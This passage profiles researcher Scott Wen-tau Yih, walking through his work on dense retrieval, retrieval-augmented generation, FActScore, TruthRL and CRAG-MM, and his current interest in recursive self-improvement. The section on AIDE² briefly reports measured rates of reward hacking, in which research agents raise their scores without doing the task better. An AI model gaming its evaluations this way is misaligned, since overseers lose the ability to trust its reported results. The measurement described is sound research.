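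That left open whether a single small model could do well on both familiar and unfamiliar data. DRAGON, a 2023 retriever by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, including Yih, did so with a BERT model the same size as DPR's encoders, by training on more varied questions and labels. The problem therefore came largely from the training data rather than a fixed limit of dense retrieval. DRAMA, a 2025 project that Yih also co-wrote, used large language models to produce more data, because small retrievers still often generalised poorly when they had little labelled data.

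### Retrieval-augmented generation

DPR's reader could only copy an answer out of a passage. A language model can generate new wording, but if it relies on what it learned in training, it may produce false information, and updating it requires retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches. Its system, RAG, uses DPR to find passages and passes each one, with the question, to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

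Nobody tells the system which passage is the right one. It instead calculates the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by adding up over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

The first factor is the probability of the passage, which comes from DPR's scores. The second is the probability BART assigns to the answer given the question and that passage. Training makes the known right answers more probable, which also raises the scores of passages that help BART produce them. It adjusts BART and the question encoder but keeps the passage embeddings fixed, so the index of 21 million passages doesn't have to be rebuilt.

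This formula describes RAG-Sequence, which assumes that the whole answer depends on one passage. The other variant, RAG-Token, adds up over the passages separately for each token $y_i$ (a word or part of a word):

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_i\sum_{z} p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1}).$$

Suppose two passages are equally probable and the answer has two tokens. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. In RAG-Sequence, each passage gives the full answer a probability of 0.09, so the average is also 0.09. RAG-Token averages the passages for each token first, which gives each token 0.5 and the full answer 0.25. RAG-Token therefore suits answers that combine facts from several passages. When it generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, it used one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*.

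The next table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. T5, in the first row, has 11 billion parameters and answers from memory after extra training on names and dates.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no retrieval | 36.6 | – | 44.7 | – |
| DPR with reader | 41.5 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
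| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

RAG did best on three of the four sets, though it led T5 by less than a point on WebQuestions. It also correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a model that can only copy answers from the passages would score zero. On quiz clues, human judges found RAG more factual than BART alone in 42.7% of pairs, and BART more factual in 7.1%.

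Lewis and colleagues also showed they could update the system's knowledge by replacing its index. They asked RAG who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With an index from the matching year, it got about 70% right. It named the 2016 holder 12% of the time with the 2018 index, and the 2018 holder 4% of the time with the 2016 index.

Patrick Lewis, then a doctoral student at University College London and Facebook, is the first of the RAG paper's twelve authors, and Yih is the ninth. Only Lewis, Karpukhin and Yih worked on both the DPR and RAG papers.

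### REPLUG and the case for retrieval

"RAG" soon came to mean something simpler: putting retrieved text into the prompt of an existing language model, without training the two together. This was often the only option, because companies gave outsiders access to their models' outputs but not to the models themselves. REPLUG, by Weijia Shi, Sewon Min and colleagues, with Yih as last author, trains only the retriever, so that it ranks documents higher if they help the language model predict text. This improved GPT-3's text prediction by 6.3% and the results of Codex, another OpenAI model, by 5.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

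In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), Yih and six colleagues argue that such additions are not enough and call for models built around retrieval to replace those that keep all their knowledge in their parameters. They say that parameter-only models make factual errors, especially about obscure subjects, and give readers no sources to check. Removing a private or copyrighted text from such a model is hard, updating it takes expensive training, and storing so much knowledge makes it very large. A model that retrieves from a collection of documents can show its sources, and its owner can add or delete documents at any time.

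They name three obstacles to this plan:

- **Relevance.** Retrievers look for text that resembles the question. This works for facts, but a maths problem may call for a theorem or a worked solution that looks quite different.
- **Integration.** Adding text to a prompt links the retriever and the language model only loosely. The model may be distracted by irrelevant passages or make statements that the passages don't support. Asai and colleagues count REPLUG among these simpler designs.
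- **Infrastructure.** Searching a trillion words takes a great deal of memory and computing power, and there were few shared tools for training such systems.

They also concede that retrieval may not eliminate invented facts, and that its value outside fact-based tasks was still an open question.

### ReasonIR and search agents

Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built ReasonIR, a retriever for questions that require reasoning, to address the first obstacle. They found that ordinary training questions averaged about 20 tokens, while those in BRIGHT, a benchmark for this kind of retrieval, averaged 194. They had a language model write about 345,000 longer or harder questions, then combined these with public data to train the 8-billion-parameter retriever.

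They couldn't choose wrong passages as DPR had, by taking ones that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Existing retrievers were too poor at these questions to find convincing wrong passages, and a passage without the answer might still be useful. So the language model also wrote the wrong passages, which were meant to look relevant but not help.

BRIGHT scores how well a retriever ranks its top ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100. ReasonIR scored 24.4, compared with 20.9 for the best earlier retriever and 14.8 for BM25. ReasonIR's lead over BM25 narrowed when GPT-4 first rewrote each question at length to spell out what information would help. ReasonIR then scored 29.9 and BM25 26.5, both ahead of the two other dense retrievers tested on the rewritten questions. Much of the benefit can therefore come from a language model reasoning before the search, even if the search only matches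 keywords, as BM25 does.

Better retrieval also improved answers. ReasonIR raised one small language model's score on MMLU from 71.1% to 75.0%, and another's on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 31.3% to 38.4%. With Contriever, an older retriever, the second model scored 36.4% on GPQA, so most of that gain didn't depend on ReasonIR's special training. These results support the claim that retrieval can help with reasoning, at least for small models. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) covers others' work on the choice of model, the training data and the training objective.

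Two 2025 papers that Yih co-wrote address the second obstacle. ImpRAG uses one model for both retrieval and writing, without a written search query, and improved results by 3.6 to 11.5 points on types of task that were not in its training. PrismRAG keeps the usual design but trains the language model on questions mixed with misleading passages, which raised factual accuracy by an average of 5.4% across 12 benchmarks. Meta was putting PrismRAG into production.

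Search agents work differently from what the position paper proposed. A language model writes a query, reads the results and searches again as it reasons. Shao and colleagues note that this has brought large improvements, but that many of these agents still use retrievers that are weak at reasoning-heavy questions. More searches don't always help. When the researchers split BRIGHT questions into simpler ones and searched for each, one retriever's score fell from 20.4 to 17.3. *Tutorial on Reasoning for IR & IR for Reasoning* (2026) lists both BRIGHT and BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, among the tests for this field.

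So the position paper was right about the value of retrieval, but language models have so far gained retrieval mostly by learning to use search as a tool, and models designed around retrieval have not replaced them. The infrastructure problem also persists. Shao and colleagues had to reduce their document collection because they lacked the computing power to use all of it.

### Students and colleagues

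Four researchers with doctorates from the University of Washington appear repeatedly in these papers. The table gives a selection from the publication list in dblp's *Scott Yih*.

| Co-author | First author, with Yih | Other papers with Yih |
|---|---|---|
| Sewon Min | *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, FActScore | DPR, REPLUG, ReasonIR |
| Weijia Shi | REPLUG, *In-Context Pretraining* | *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, OpenScholar |
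| Akari Asai | *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions*, the 2024 position paper, OpenScholar | DRAGON, DR Tulu |
| Rulin Shao | ReasonIR, DR Tulu | OpenScholar, *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* |

Asai's *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions* also relates to the relevance problem, since its retriever, TART, lets users describe in plain words the kind of document they want. OpenScholar answers questions from the scientific literature, and DR Tulu trains a model to do longer research tasks. Shao worked on ReasonIR through a mentoring programme run by the university and Meta.

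Luke Zettlemoyer, who holds posts at both institutions, co-wrote most of the papers in the table and had been the last author of QuAC. Oğuz and Xilun Chen, also at Meta, worked with Yih on several retrievers after DPR, including DRAGON and DRAMA. Xi Victoria Lin, a former intern of his at Microsoft, was his co-author again at Meta on DRAMA, ImpRAG and ReasonIR.

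## How has he worked on factuality, and what is his role now?

A language model can make false statements even when retrieval puts the right documents in its prompt. In 2023 Yih and his colleagues published a method for measuring how much of a long answer is true. Several of his later papers are about training models to make fewer false claims.

### FActScore: checking a text claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" is too crude. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained about 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked each fact against a chosen source.

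The result is a measure of factual precision, the share of the claims in a text that a reliable source supports. If a biography makes 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 13 of them, it scores 13/20, or 65%. For a text $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$, and a source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that it answers.

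The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but opinions and contested subjects don't, so the method doesn't suit them.

The team asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, first split each biography into claims, and freelancers corrected the result. Other freelancers then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

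| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a search engine | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These are scores for early 2023 systems. All three did worse on obscure people, and ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known to 16% for the rarest. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start. Min and colleagues suggest this is because texts usually begin with basic facts such as nationality, which are also common in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

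Perplexity's score was surprisingly low, given that it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. This is partly because irrelevant claims lower a system's score, and Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person. If only relevant claims counted, its score would be about 85%. Its citations didn't indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

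### Automating the check

Min and colleagues built an automatic version to avoid paying people for every test. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model judges whether the claim is true. They tried ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's LLaMA as judges. In one variant, a claim also has to pass a second check, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a retrieval-based model can fill it in.

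The table shows the score that each method gave the three systems. The closer it is to the human score, the better.

| Who or what checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without retrieval | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with retrieval and the second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

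Without retrieval, ChatGPT accepted far too many false claims. The paper's headline error rate of under 2% depends on choosing the best method for each system, because the method that came closest for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was almost 10 points too low for Perplexity. The total can also be accurate even when individual claims are misjudged. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than LLaMA, but its mistakes mostly went in the same direction, while LLaMA's tended to cancel out.

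Both of the best methods still ranked the three systems correctly. The team used them to compare 12 language models and a set of human-written biographies, 6,500 texts in all. Checking these by hand would have cost $26,000. Every model scored well below the human-written texts.

Yih was the fifth of the paper's nine authors, and Sewon Min and Kalpesh Krishna were the core contributors. Other researchers used the measure within months, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

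### Why a short answer can score well

FActScore measures precision but not recall, which here means how much of the important information a text covers. A model that makes three safe, correct claims about a politician scores 100%, while one that gets 13 out of 20 right scores 65% despite giving much more information. Refusing to answer can also raise a model's score, because the average excludes refusals. A model that would score 65% on one biography and 25% on another averages 45% if it writes both, but scores 65% if it declines to write the second.

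Min and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals with every score. In the comparison of 12 models, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT, and refused slightly less often.

Measuring recall directly requires a list of what a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025), by another team, supplies such lists, some of them drawn from popular answers on Reddit. It also found that existing ways of splitting up a text often miss facts that span several sentences. Such facts are less common in biographies than in other long answers.

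A simpler option is to set a target number of supported claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also by others, uses a target of 64. On this kind of measure, the answer with 13 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 65% and a recall of 13/64, or 20%, giving an F1 score of 31%. The answer with three correct claims has perfect precision but a recall of only 5%, giving an F1 score of 9%. The longer answer now scores higher, but a fixed target is arbitrary and penalises short answers to simple questions.

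### Keeping a model to its sources

Two of Yih's other papers try to prevent errors while the model is writing. The first, *Trusting Your Evidence*, came out in the same month as FActScore, with Weijia Shi as first author and Yih as last. It deals with models that ignore a document because it conflicts with what they learned in training. The method, context-aware decoding, compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the document, and favours words that the document makes more likely:

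$$p(y)\propto p(y\mid\text{document})\left(\frac{p(y\mid\text{document})}{p(y\mid\text{no document})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a document names a company's new chief executive, but the model learned the old name in training. Without the document, the model gives the new name a probability of 0.1 and the old name 0.9. With the document, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new name gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 and the old name gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4. The new name's probability is then 1.6/2.0, or 80%. According to the abstract in *Wen-tau Yih*, the ACL Anthology's list of his papers, the method raised LLaMA's score on a measure of factuality in summaries by 14.3% without further training. The method would be harmful if the document were wrong, because it makes the model give the document more weight.

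The second, *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2025), gives a model a memory that takes in retrieved passages and fact-checking results during writing, so the model can correct a false claim before finishing. On four sets of questions, this raised VeriScore, a later measure similar to FActScore, by 2 to 6 points without making the answers less helpful.

### Harder prompts and better rewards

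By 2025 the existing tests had become too easy to separate the best models, and people had not verified many of the prompts. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a large set of new prompts with the help of a language model, and people then refined them. Each prompt had to ask for facts, be answerable and have only one reasonable interpretation. Human judges checked the answers of six leading models, and Chen and colleagues report that about 40% of the claims were not factual, compared with about 10% on other datasets. The prompts are hard partly because models must reason about obscure facts. Yih is the last of the six authors.

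*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by Xilun Chen, Yih and six colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make models more factual. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. If the score measured only factual precision, the model could learn to write very little, so the team also rewards detail. A third part of the reward, relevance to the question, keeps the model from earning points with true but irrelevant statements. The team evaluated its models on six datasets, including FActScore's 183 biographies and the harder part of FACTORY. Their paper puts the precision of leading models on FACTORY at about 40%, although Chen and colleagues' own figures imply about 60%.

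Refusals need separate treatment because declining to answer is better than giving a false answer but worse than giving a correct one. Most training for short questions uses a binary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a model guesses correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward for guessing is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is never lower than the −1 it gets for declining, so always guessing maximizes its expected reward.

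*TruthRL* (2025), by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, including Yih, uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's chance of being correct is above 50%.

The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose there are two answers, one declining to answer and one false. With the binary reward, both score −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the ternary reward, they score 0 and −1, averaging −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to decline.

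In the experiments, the binary reward quickly reduced refusals to almost zero, while the ternary reward preserved a meaningful number. With the ternary reward, refusals rose on one group of questions and fell on another during training, so it didn't simply make the model more cautious.

In 2015, Yih worked on the problem of when not to answer with WikiQA. FActScore excludes refusals from its average, while TruthRL assigns them a separate value.

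### CRAG-MM: questions about what a person is looking at

Yih also worked on tests for complete retrieval-augmented systems. CRAG, from 2024, was the basis for a competition at KDD, a major data mining conference. Its successor, CRAG-MM, came out in October 2025 and added images and conversations. Many of the images are egocentric, meaning they show a scene as a camera in the wearer's glasses would capture it.

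This makes retrieval harder. Someone might look at a parked car and ask what it costs, then ask how it compares with last year's model. The system has to recognise the car from a picture that may be blurred or badly framed, find the price, and work out that "it" in the second question means the car. If the system misidentifies the car, the later searches are useless, however good the retriever is.

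CRAG-MM won the best paper award in the Datasets and Benchmarks track at KDD 2026, according to Yih. dblp lists 41 authors for the paper, with Jiaqi Wang first, Yih 40th and Xin Luna Dong last. Dong was also the last author of CRAG and TruthRL.

### His present role and research aims

In December 2026, Yih's website listed his current posts at FAIR and the University of Washington, but Meta's page, *Scott Wen-tau Yih*, was out of date. It still used the group's old name, Facebook AI Research, and listed his recent work as knowledge base embedding, semantic parsing and question answering, which he worked on at Microsoft.

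In January 2026, Yih described his focus on his website's *Bio* page as neural retrieval and retrieval-augmented generation. By December, he described it as memory and groups of agents for automated research. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program, and use the results to decide what to do next.

He wants to know how a group of agents can turn "individual attempts into cumulative progress". Agents working alone may repeat experiments that others have already found useless. Yih therefore studies shared, lasting records of their work, which agents can use to coordinate experiments, check earlier findings and choose what to try next. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) work on a similar idea in *AutoScientists*, where teams of agents organise themselves to run long series of scientific experiments.

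He is particularly interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods used to improve them or their successors. In the longer term, he aims to build research systems that propose ideas, test them against evidence and use the results to improve their own methods.

### What recursive self-improvement can look like

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, provide a concrete example, in which Yih was not involved. Their system, AIDE², has two loops:

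1. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a higher score. It has a fixed budget and sees a public score for each attempt.
2. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system tests the new version on the same tasks and grades it on hidden data, which the research agent never sees.
3. If the new version has a higher grade than the best so far, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

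Only the code around the language models changes, including how the research agent searches for solutions and what it keeps in memory. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. On four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, the final version did at least as well as the engineers' agent.

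The team also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without doing the job better. On a type of task not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

Improving an agent is easier than improving the process that improves it. During the main run, the agent that proposed the rewrites stayed the same, so the system wasn't getting better at making improvements. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the improved agents, it still found useful changes, but they couldn't establish whether it did the job better than the engineers' agent because more runs would have been too expensive.

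### How his earlier work connects

Some of the accepted rewrites in AIDE² changed how the agent compresses and manages its memory, and memory is also central to Yih's plans. He distinguishes memory within a language model from memory that agents share, and has already co-written papers on the first kind. *Memory Layers at Scale*, with Vincent-Pierre Berges as first author, appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. A memory layer in a neural network stores information in a large table of learned entries and looks up only a few at a time, so a model can hold more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. Later that year, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* applied the idea to models that keep learning after their main training.

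A shared record is closer to the document collections in Yih's retrieval work, since agents can read it, add to it and check where a finding came from. Agents also need to know what other scientists have found. Yih says grounding research systems in the scientific literature connects them to his earlier work on retrieval and factuality. OpenScholar is one such system, and another is DR Tulu, whose grading criteria change during training.

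These projects provide parts of the system he describes, but none of the ten papers featured on his website is about groups of agents. The one 2026 paper in *Wen-tau Yih* returns to his first research subject, extracting facts from web pages. In it, language models answered questions about such pages accurately but still had trouble extracting facts on a large scale, and supplying them with extracted facts improved their answers. His website doesn't discuss AI risk, safety or governance.

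### Honours and conference service

The ACL named Yih a Fellow on 11 December 2024, one of nine that year. *ACL Fellows 2024* (Zhao, 2024) gives the citation as "significant contributions to information extraction and question answering, neural retrieval and retrieval-augmented generation". The citation covers his work from Illinois to Meta but doesn't mention factuality.

The fellowship recognises members for exceptional research, service or teaching, according to the ACL. Two of his co-authors, Jianfeng Gao and Jimmy Lin, became Fellows in the same year. Dan Roth became a Fellow in 2012, Luke Zettlemoyer in 2021, and Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Peter Clark in 2025.

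The KDD prize is his third paper award, after those for S2Net in 2011 and STAGG in 2015. He has also helped run conferences. After the email conference in 2009, he was program co-chair of CoNLL in 2014 and of EMNLP, one of the largest conferences on language processing, in 2021. Program chairs oversee the reviewing and selection of papers. As a senior area chair, he has supervised reviewing in one part of the conference for ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and EACL, and for the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.
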